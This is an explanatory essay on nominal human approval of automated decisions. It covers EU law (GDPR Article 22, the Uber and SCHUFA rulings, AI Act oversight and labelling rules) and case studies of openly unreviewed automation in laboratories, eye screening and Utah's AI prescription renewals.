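Suppose a company's lack of review would cost it €1 million in court, and a false record would add a €1 million penalty for deception. If it admits that nobody reviewed, it pays €1 million, but if it records nominal approvals, it pays €2 million when the truth comes out and nothing otherwise. The false record is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%, or below 20% if the penalty is €4 million. A company that cared only about money might therefore prefer the false record, unless penalties were high or discovery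 was likely. Timestamps and former employees make discovery more likely.

Openness can also protect an organisation by starting the time limit for lawsuits. Rentsch, one of the two remaining plaintiffs, received a letter in 2016 that named PxDx as the process behind a refusal. He sued in 2023 and said he had learned what PxDx did only from that year's ProPublica article. Because of the letter, the judge dismissed two of his three claims as too late. The judge let the third proceed because its deadline depended on what he actually knew, and the letter's mention of PxDx did not prove that he understood the process. A letter stating that no doctor had looked at his case might have ended that claim too.

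The safest record for an employee like Lee may be an entry such as "released unread, 400 scans assigned today." It would admit that she did not look, but it would also show why, and she would not be lying. Her employer may not want this entry, because it would also be evidence that the hospital was negligent. The hospital designs the form, so Lee may have no way to write this down.

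## What does European law count as human review, and what must be recorded?

In the European Union, some of a person's rights depend on whether a human took part in a decision about that person, so a false record of approval can do harm long before anyone sues. Suppose a German bank's loan-scoring software refuses Anna Keller's application, and a loan officer named Weber approves the refusal after two seconds without opening her file. The bank logs the refusal as "approved by Weber" and tells Keller by letter that its credit team has assessed her application.

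### Decisions that rest "solely" on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing a loan is a standard example. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The company must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

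European regulators, in guidelines they last revised in February 2018, rejected the idea that any human step is enough to make a decision no longer "solely" automated and so take it outside Article 22. Green and Wagner both worry about this loophole. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the passage of the guidelines that forbids "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Weber may have the authority and competence, but she considered no data, so under the guidelines the bank's software made the decision alone and her click does not take Keller's case outside Article 22.

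Under the guidelines, a company assessing a system's privacy risks should also record how much humans are involved and at what stage. That record describes the process as a whole, so the company could write that a loan officer reviews every refusal without having to note whether Weber reviewed Keller's.

Regulators have not settled how much examination is enough. In *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority asked for views because nobody had yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a report on human oversight in September 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the report is not binding and covers common flawed assumptions and practical safeguards.

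Weber's two-second approval, given without a file, should fail any of these tests. According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, Article 22's main practical aim is to prevent wrong or discriminatory results from purely machine-based processing. Her click doesn't serve that aim, because she would have approved a wrong refusal too.

### Uber's "symbolic act"

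On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's claim of human review. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, notes the lack of personal contact with the drivers. When the drivers asked Uber for information about the decisions, it replied that its employees had made them. A lower court had accepted that account in 2021.

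According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, however, the appeal court found on the facts that Uber's reviews were only a symbolic act, and it rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information that would explain the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's note, treats the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement should include. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, which was one weakness in its case.

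Logging an employee's name with every deactivation would not have filled that gap. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so a company that relies on human review needs evidence of what the reviewer knew and did. The bank could show a court Weber's training certificates, but it would struggle to explain why the review took only two seconds.

The same court decided two related cases that day. WageIndicator reports that drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, had asked about its "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" and how it allocated journeys, while other Uber drivers had asked about ride matching, pricing and average ratings. The court found that several of these processes were automated decisions too. So a score can count as a decision even if a person might act on it later.

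These are rulings by one national court on requests for information, and they depend heavily on the evidence. Another company might persuade a court that its reviewers actually examine cases.

### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about scores, and its interpretation applies throughout the EU. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

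The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges worried that people would otherwise lack legal protection, because SCHUFA could reply that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

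The ruling gives Keller a second argument against Weber's approval. Besides arguing that Weber did not really take part, she can argue that the score had determined the outcome before Weber saw it. This argument might work even if Weber had read the file, provided that Weber nearly always followed the score.

The approval rate can help show how strongly the bank relies on the software. If loan officers uphold 99% of the refusals, Keller has a good argument that the bank relies on it heavily. The bank could reply that its officers judge each case independently and that the software is usually right, but it would need evidence, such as decisions the officers recorded before seeing the score. The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be.

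### Rights that Keller doesn't know she has

Because Weber's approval doesn't count as human involvement, Keller still has her rights under Article 22. She is unlikely to use them. According to the letter, the credit team assessed her application, so she has no reason to ask for human intervention or for the logic behind an automated decision.

Even if Keller did ask, the log could mislead the bank's own staff. A privacy officer who looked up her case would see Weber's name and might sincerely reply that no solely automated decision took place. Keller would probably give up, and the bank would have refused a valid request without anyone intending to.

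Keller would lose a useful explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that people in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. That explanation might show Keller that the software had used an old address or counted a debt twice.

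If the bank's letter said "decided automatically, not reviewed", she would know what to ask for. But it would also raise the question of whether the bank may automate loan refusals at all. The bank would need one of the three exceptions, and regulators read the contract exception narrowly. A bank without an exception breaks the law even if it records a nominal approval, because the decision is still automated. The recorded approval only makes the breach harder to find. Fines for violating these rights can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

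### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The GDPR's test is whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves, and its strictest general duties cover systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, or the deployer, which uses it. In Keller's case, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the bank.

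Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including credit scoring, recruitment, policing and border control. It covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims. A European version of Smith's software might therefore not count as high-risk.

The current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and to stop the system.

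These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, much like the American policy that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Even if the software company gave Weber a clear explanation of every score, a button to reverse it and a warning about automation bias, she could still approve a hundred refusals without reading them.

Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The bank must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The support requirement could be the most important here. A bank that gives Weber 2,000 refusals a day to review has arguably not supported her, whatever her qualifications, although the article sets no minimum time per case.

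### Two people and a face

The Act requires human verification of individual results in one area, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces). Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose cameras at a football ground match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans. Two guards have to check the match before anyone turns the visitor away. Article 12 requires the system's log to record who the two guards were, when the system was in use, which database it searched and which image led to the match.

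Such a log is far better than "approved by Weber", because an investigator could look at the same image and ask both guards about it. But it does not have to show how long either guard looked, or whether the second guard knew the first one's answer. Two guards at one screen might rarely check independently, like the nurses Westbrook and colleagues observed, and the log would still contain two names. The football club could plant false matches to find out whether its guards check independently.

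The requirement also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards sometimes have to act quickly, but a wrong match can do particular harm in these areas.

The table shows how much each provision would prove about a single case.

| Provision | What a deployer or provider could show | What it would prove about one decision |
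|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4), abilities of overseers | Screens, explanations and a working stop button | Someone could have examined it |
| Article 14(5), biometric matches | Confirmations by two people | Two people confirmed the match, but perhaps without looking carefully |
| Article 12, logs | Recorded events and, for biometric matches, the names of the people who verified them | Who took part, but not what they examined |
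| Article 26(2), staffing | Job descriptions, training records and staffing levels | A suitable person had the job of overseeing the system |
| Article 26(5) and (6), monitoring and logs | Monitoring reports and at least six months of logs | Usually nothing directly, but an auditor can look for very fast approvals |

Together, these records could support a claim that a review took place or show that none did. If the bank's logs show that Weber had access to the full files but opened none of 400 in a week, an authority will know that she was able to oversee the software but didn't.

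Two other duties should help Keller even if the bank insists that Weber made the decision, because neither depends on the decision being "solely" automated. A deployer must tell people when it uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets someone affected by a sufficiently serious decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. Keller would then know that the software existed, though the bank could still mislead her by describing it as a mere aid to Weber's judgement.

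### Can an approval step make a system low-risk?

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), whether a system is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it to do. A provider can't exempt a system from these duties "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", such as an approval button, and arguing that a person now makes the decisions.

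The Act does contain exemptions, in Article 6(3), for systems that are unlikely to influence a decision much. A system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk class if the provider intends it only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicates or sorting documents into categories
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
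- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless there is proper human review
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or economic situation. The bank's software scores individual applicants, so it doesn't qualify for any of them.

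For other systems, the amount of human work can help show that the software's task is narrow or preparatory. Suppose a benefits office buys software that shows a clerk the legal provisions relevant to each claim. The draft guidelines suggest showing the provisions could be preparatory, since it doesn't evaluate the claim. If the software recommended granting or refusing the claim, it would play a decisive role, even if the clerk had to approve every recommendation. Providers can't avoid this by splitting the software into several modules, because the guidelines treat modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

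Nominal approval could cause trouble under the exemption for detecting patterns. Suppose the software compares clerks' completed decisions with earlier ones and flags those that look inconsistent. A clerk may then change a decision, but only after a "proper" review, which the guidelines describe as "meaningful and comprehensive". The review should cover both the software's result and the material behind the original decision. However, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, so it could sincerely describe a careful review that its customers never carry out.

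The provider must document its assessment and register the exempted system in an EU database. Authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But they can learn little about what the clerks do from an assessment of the system's intended use.

Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) points to a related passage on employment, which says a system can be high-risk without making the decision itself if the person who decides relies significantly on its output. That resembles the test in the SCHUFA case. Arthur Cox (2026), another law firm, also reads the draft guidelines as saying that human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status.

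The Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year. The draft leaves the duties of providers and deployers to separate guidelines. Even the final text will not bind courts, so a provider could challenge the guidelines' reading on human involvement, although that reading follows closely from the Act's classification of systems by their intended purpose.

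### Review the text or label it

European law's clearest test of nominal approval applies to publishing. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They may omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

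Suppose a news site uses AI to write reports on town council meetings. It can have an editor review each report, publish the reports unreviewed with a label, or have an editor only click "approve" on each report and leave the label off.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) rule out the third option. Human review means a "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and it must at least include checking the facts. It isn't enough to correct the grammar, have an editorial policy, let a second AI system review the text, or give it "cursory editorial approval". If the site uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off, it loses the exception.

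These guidelines, which do not bind courts either, come closer than any other European text here to the definition of substantive review. In one less careful example, they accept AI-generated public safety warnings that a public official "approved" before they went out, but do not mention what the official checked. The Commission presumably assumes that the official examined the warnings, the same assumption people make about Weber.

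The weak point is evidence that review took place. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) gives organisations a way to show that they comply. Its final commitment requires an organisation without established media procedures to adopt a policy for human review or editorial control that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and outlines the measures and staff that ensure adequate review. But the organisation does not have to document "individual instances" of review. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

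So the news site needs a policy and a named person responsible, which are the easiest parts of a review process to produce without reviewing anything. It can omit the label from a report that nobody read, and it need not keep a record of that report's review for an inspector to question.

### What an unreviewed article costs

In this invented example, a proper review costs the site €15 per article, and a label costs it €5 because some readers leave. If an authority proves that an unlabelled article went unreviewed, the fine and bad publicity cost the site €200 for that article. These figures leave out any value the site places on accuracy or honesty.

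The label is cheaper than the review, so the site's choice is between the label and a false claim of review. The expected cost of a false claim is €200 multiplied by the chance that an authority proves the claim false, so it is cheaper than the €5 label if that chance is below 2.5%. If readers disliked labels so much that each one cost the site €20, the €15 review would be cheaper than the label, and a false claim would be cheaper than the review if the chance were below 7.5%.

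The incentive therefore depends on how much readers mind the label and how easily authorities can prove that a review didn't happen. The code probably makes this harder to prove by not requiring a record of each review. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a large company, but it doesn't deter much if nobody expects to be caught.

The code's supervision rules may weaken the deterrent further. If the Commission has assessed a code as adequate, authorities will focus on whether signatories carry out its measures. Organisations that haven't signed can expect more requests for information. A signatory with a well-written policy and a careless editor might therefore attract less attention than a careful publisher that never signed, even though a policy alone is not enough under the guidelines.

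An authority could still use the staffing outline to judge whether the claimed review was feasible. If one editor reviews 400 AI-written reports in an eight-hour day, each report gets 72 seconds, which is too short to check the facts of a council meeting. At 15 minutes each, the reports would take one editor 100 hours, or more than twelve working days. The site's reports are public, so anyone could count them and complain to the authority.

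There are good reasons not to require a record for every article. Such records might expose journalists' sources or let officials monitor editors' decisions, and the code promises to protect editorial independence. They would also burden small publishers. And if the record were only a box marked "reviewed", editors could tick it without reading the article.

A more useful rule would require the site to save the version the editor approved. Without it, nobody can tell whether AI changed the text after sign-off, and under the guidelines such a change removes the exception. The site could also briefly record which facts an editor checked in a random sample of articles. The code lets signatories record more about the nature of the review, so a publisher that wants to prove its reviews are real can already do this.

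The EU's icon for fully AI-generated content shows only that AI produced the text. A publisher can also put it on text that an editor has checked thoroughly, so readers who see the icon know to be careful but can't tell whether anyone checked the facts. Readers of an unlabelled report know even less, since they can't tell whether a journalist wrote it, an editor reviewed AI text, or an editor approved AI text without reading it.

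### When the rules start to apply

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely because the technical standards that providers need were late.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI-generated text, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
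| High-risk uses on the Annex III list, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, the day it was signed according to European Parliament and Council records. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 May. That can't be right, because Parliament adopted its position only on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026).

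If a provider places a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the bank in the example bought its software in 2026 and the design stayed the same, Article 14 might never apply to it. Keller would still have her rights under the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

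The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems came out in October 2026 and covers providers' quality management, European Parliament Research reports. The others were still under development, so for now companies have few agreed technical details on what effective oversight looks like.

### May a deployer write "not reviewed"?

Once the high-risk duties apply, a bank could probably record "decided automatically, not reviewed" for a single loan without breaking the AI Act. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system, and Article 26 requires the bank to assign someone to do so. Neither requires this person to approve every output. The bank could have a trained employee watch the refusal rate, read a random sample of files, and stop the software when something looks wrong. That employee would be overseeing the system even though nobody looked at Keller's case.

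If the bank recorded that nobody oversees the system, by contrast, it would be admitting a breach of Article 26. It therefore needs one entry stating whether anyone examined Keller's application, and another naming whoever oversees the software and describing what they do.

Other laws may still forbid the decision. The answer depends on the use:

| Use | May nobody review the individual case? |
|---|---|
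| Loan refusals, with a valid exception under GDPR Article 22 | Yes, but the bank has to respect the applicant's rights, including any right to human intervention |
| Loan refusals, without an exception | No |
| Face recognition at a football ground | No, because two people have to verify a match before anyone acts on it |
| Face recognition by police, where the law waives the two-person check | Perhaps for the match itself, but other rules restrict police decisions that rest solely on software |
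| AI-written news on public matters | Yes, with a label |

Under the EU's new consumer credit rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for human intervention when the credit check involves automated processing, even if a loan officer took part.

In the cases marked "no", writing "approved by Weber" would not make the decision lawful. If the bank sent the log to an authority as proof of review, it could commit a second breach, because the AI Act sets separate fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities misleading information.

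None of the AI Act provisions described here clearly requires the bank to log that nobody examined a particular loan application. By contrast, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users whether they used automated means to remove a post. A bank that records "not reviewed" for each case therefore does so largely by choice, and it creates evidence that a competitor with nominal approvals doesn't have to hand over.

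## What are the benefits and costs of admitting that no one reviewed?

For years, organisations in a few fields have let software make decisions alone and recorded that it did. Their experience is the best evidence on whether recording the lack of review does any good.

### Laboratory results that nobody reads first

When a hospital laboratory measures the potassium in a blood sample, a technologist traditionally looks at the number before the doctor gets it. Many laboratories now let software release the result if it passes a set of rules, a practice called autoverification.

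The rules check for signs that a result is wrong. Red blood cells that burst in the tube leak potassium and haemoglobin, so the software holds a potassium result if the analyser detects too much haemoglobin. It also compares the result with the patient's previous one, because a sudden jump may mean someone mixed up two samples. It holds impossible combinations too, such as more albumin (one of the proteins in blood) than total protein. A technologist investigates the held results.

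The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, expects the laboratory's director to approve autoverification and staff to test the rules before they use them. Staff must also run control samples with known values and be able to switch autoverification off quickly. The computer must record which results it released by itself, and when.

This last requirement produces a record of no review, which is mainly useful for finding results that need rechecking. If someone mistypes the limit in the potassium rule on Monday and a colleague notices on Thursday, the laboratory can list every potassium result that the software released in between and recheck them. If the log had credited each result to the technologist on duty, nobody could tell which results a person had examined and which only the faulty rule had passed.

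Krasowski and colleagues reported in 2014 that the share of chemistry results released this way at the University of Iowa had risen from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. Technologists there look at about one result in 200, and they know that the software held it for a reason. A doctor who gets many trivial prescribing alerts can't assume that there is a good reason for each one.

The human check that laboratories gave up may not have been very good. In a Dutch experiment from 2000, Oosterhuis and colleagues altered 163 of 5,421 test results. Nine clinical chemists checking by hand caught between 24% and 71% of the errors, and two programs caught 72% and 78%. The experiment is old, and the researchers invented the errors, so the rates for real mistakes could differ. There are also many real mistakes that neither kind of checker can catch. In a 2007 study of an Italian hospital laboratory, Carraro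 and Plebani traced 62% of errors to steps before the analysis, such as taking blood from the wrong patient.

### An eye test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but many patients skip the yearly eye examination. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, software that checks for this damage without a doctor. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software refers the patient to a specialist, recommends another test in 12 months, or reports that the pictures aren't good enough to use.

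Before the FDA's decision, Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It flagged 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. It therefore misses about one in eight of the patients who should see a specialist. A clinic can plan around this weakness because the researchers measured it, but Smith's employer has no comparable figure for her approvals.

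American clinics bill for the test under a code for "autonomous" analysis, so the paperwork shows that no doctor took part. A different code applies when a doctor reads the photographs remotely. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for wrong results when a clinic uses the software as labelled, but not when a clinic ignores a referral. The American Medical Association has asked all developers of autonomous medical AI to accept this kind of liability.

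If no doctor is recorded as having reviewed a scan, an injured patient's lawyer has no doctor to sue for misreading it. That probably made it easier to agree on who should pay, though the maker also had a commercial reason to accept liability, since few clinics would buy a test that left them liable for a diagnosis they never made.

Automating the test also got more people tested. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues found that everyone offered the automated test completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. The gain came from doing the test on the spot, so it is not evidence for or against admitting that no one reviewed the result.

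### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by the company Doctronic. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the problems the system is meant to ease, including a shortage of clinicians and the cost of seeing one. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

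The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though its title still says "Draft". The system may renew 192 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances, and only for patients who already have a prescription. It confirms the patient's identity, checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, and then asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

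Physician review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Who gets a physician's review | When |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Published accounts of these phases differ. Nonalgorithmic describes 250 and 1,000 requests for each group of medicines, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in phase two. The difference matters to patients because in phase two a patient may take the pills for a week before a doctor reviews the request, and a doctor may never review it. The state does expect companies in such trials to publish their current phase and the dates it changed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's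 *Regulatory Relief Process*.

Doctors objected early. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for continued physician oversight.

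### Nine objections in a hundred

Fierce Healthcare reports that the trial was still in phase one after seven months. Its results for the first five months therefore come from a system in which doctors reviewed renewals, and they can't show how unreviewed renewals turn out.

The figures do show that the doctors were reviewing the cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. Per 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned nine, and the second found about six of those appropriate.

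The 97% agreement rate is generous because second physicians saw only the disputed cases, so their reviews could raise the rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the other 91 cases, they might have questioned some of those. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring about the AI, but it also gives some reason to doubt using a single physician's opinion as the standard.

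Physicians also considered the system "overly cautious" in 31% of the requests it would not approve. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would help patients who are needlessly sent to a doctor, but the agreement figures come from the cautious version, so someone would have to measure agreement again.

Nonalgorithmic cites later figures, covering January to September, from an October report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 cases, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up at least 2.2%, close to the 3% from the first five months. Doctronic has reported no adverse events. The company supplied all these figures, and ten volunteer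 clinicians are now reviewing them for the state.

Even if none of the 250 patients in phase one suffers a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual 95% standard. After 1,250 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%, or one in 417. That rate could still mean many injuries for a service that hopes to renew hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. These limits also assume that someone would notice an injury, which a patient's own doctor might attribute to the illness.

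### The named prescriber

Utah's records are open in some ways. Doctronic must tell patients they are dealing with an AI before discussing the prescription, and patients can ask for a human physician at any point. It must log every step of the AI's decision. The contract also requires Doctronic to mark AI renewals as such for the pharmacist, who can send any of them to a physician.

But the state also promises in the contract not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no contact with the patient. The contract therefore allows for renewals that carry the name of a doctor who did nothing, much like Smith's refusals. The label for pharmacists makes this far less misleading than a signature alone. A patient might see only the doctor's name on the bottle, although the website has already told them about the AI.

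Patients may also struggle to get the log. The contract excuses Doctronic's AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient, so even a complete log could be of little use to the patient.

Responsibility is less clear than for the eye test. According to Nonalgorithmic, a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article on the trial found that Doctronic's terms of service deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require arbitration. But the state's contract leaves patients' legal remedies intact, and the company has malpractice insurance. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out whether a company in this position bears the responsibility that a signing doctor would. The state's slides list clearer liability terms as a planned change.

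### Openness or an easier task?

Laboratories and eye clinics seem to do well without a reviewer, and they are open about not having one. This openness may not explain their results, because their tasks are also much easier to automate than Smith's.

| Task | Does the software have the facts it needs? | How do people find its errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a potassium result | Mostly: the measurement, the sample's quality, earlier results | Control samples and repeat tests |
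| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Yes, if the photographs are clear | Experts read the same eyes |
| Renewing a prescription in Utah | Partly: the patient's answers and pharmacy data | Physicians' reviews, complaints |
| Refusing a blood test at Smith's insurer | No, because it sees only the codes | Successful appeals |

Utah's system is in between. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers note that no public information shows it has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, although some of the drugs on its list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests. It can ask patients whether they have had the test, but they may not remember the result. A physician who reviews only what the AI has gathered would miss the same problem, as Smith does when she reads the same codes as the software.

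In favour of AI renewal, Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise weighs access to a patient's full record against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew. If a busy doctor would have signed the renewal after a glance, the AI's eight-part questionnaire may well be an improvement. But Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, he often finds their history or situation has changed.

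No study separates the effect of openness from the effect of an easy task. Doing so would require running the same software under two labels and comparing the errors. There is one indirect sign that openness matters. In 2021, Wu and colleagues found that 126 of 130 FDA-cleared medical AI devices had been tested only retrospectively, on data collected earlier. IDx-DR, by contrast, had to pass a trial on new patients in working clinics. Regulators had good reason to ask for more because no doctor would catch its mistakes. A device that assists a doctor can seem safe because of the doctor, even if nobody has measured how often the doctor corrects it.

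Admitting that no one reviewed probably improves safety mainly by removing an excuse for not testing the software. It has that benefit only if someone, such as a regulator or an accreditor, reads the record and insists on the test.

### "Dictated but not read"

Some doctors end a letter with "dictated but not read". This means the doctor spoke the letter into a recorder, a typist or software transcribed it, and the doctor sent it without reading it. The phrase plainly records that no one reviewed the letter, but the practice has no rules, validation or way to shut it off.

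Unread letters contain mistakes. In a 2018 study of 217 clinical notes, Zhou and colleagues found about 7.4 errors per 100 words in text straight from speech recognition software. The rate fell to 0.4 after a professional transcriptionist corrected the notes, and to 0.3 after the doctor reviewed and signed them. The transcriptionist made most of the improvement, but the doctor still removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, and only the doctor knew what they had meant to dictate.

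The phrase gives a colleague who reads "15 mg" a reason to doubt it. But it doesn't show which of the letter's 400 words is wrong, so the colleague has to phone about every important detail or take a chance. The doctor saves five minutes, and each later reader has to spend time checking. If the doctor's office prints the phrase on every letter, including those the doctor did read, it no longer helps anyone tell which letters went unread.

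The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which sets conditions for hospitals treating Medicare patients, requires the responsible person to authenticate each entry in a patient's record. Its guidance for inspectors rejects systems in which a doctor authenticates an entry they could not review, for example because nobody had typed it yet. A hospital also can't count an entry as authenticated just because the doctor didn't object in time.

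This rule gets rid of the signatures that are certain to be nominal, since nobody can examine a document that doesn't exist. But it only requires that the signer had the chance to read the document, so a doctor who opens a finished letter and signs it after one second still complies.

Neither the honest phrase nor the signature rule makes anyone read the letter. In the laboratory, by contrast, the entry "released automatically" is tied to a rule that staff have tested and can switch off. An insurer that only printed "not reviewed" on Smith's refusals would, like the letter-writers, be admitting the lack of review without adding a safeguard.

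### When disclosure makes advice worse

Candour might even make things worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in 2005 with jars of coins. Some participants looked at a jar briefly from a distance and estimated how much money it held. Others saw the jar up close and advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Those who were paid for high estimates suggested $20.16 if the person they advised didn't know about their incentive and $24.16 if the person did. People who had been warned discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who had not been warned. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the discount, or because they feel free to mislead someone who has been given a fair warning.

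An insurer could reason the same way. Once it tells patients in its letters that nobody reviewed the refusal, its managers may feel that patients know the risk and can appeal, and they may let the software refuse more claims. Patients would probably discount the refusals too little, as the estimators did, because they can't tell from "not reviewed" how often the software is wrong.

Cain and colleagues found the effect again in further experiments in 2011, but other later studies suggest it is less general. Ismayilov and Potters found in 2013 that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. In 2014, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. Sah found in 2019 that disclosure could reduce bias when advisers were reminded of a professional duty to put clients first.

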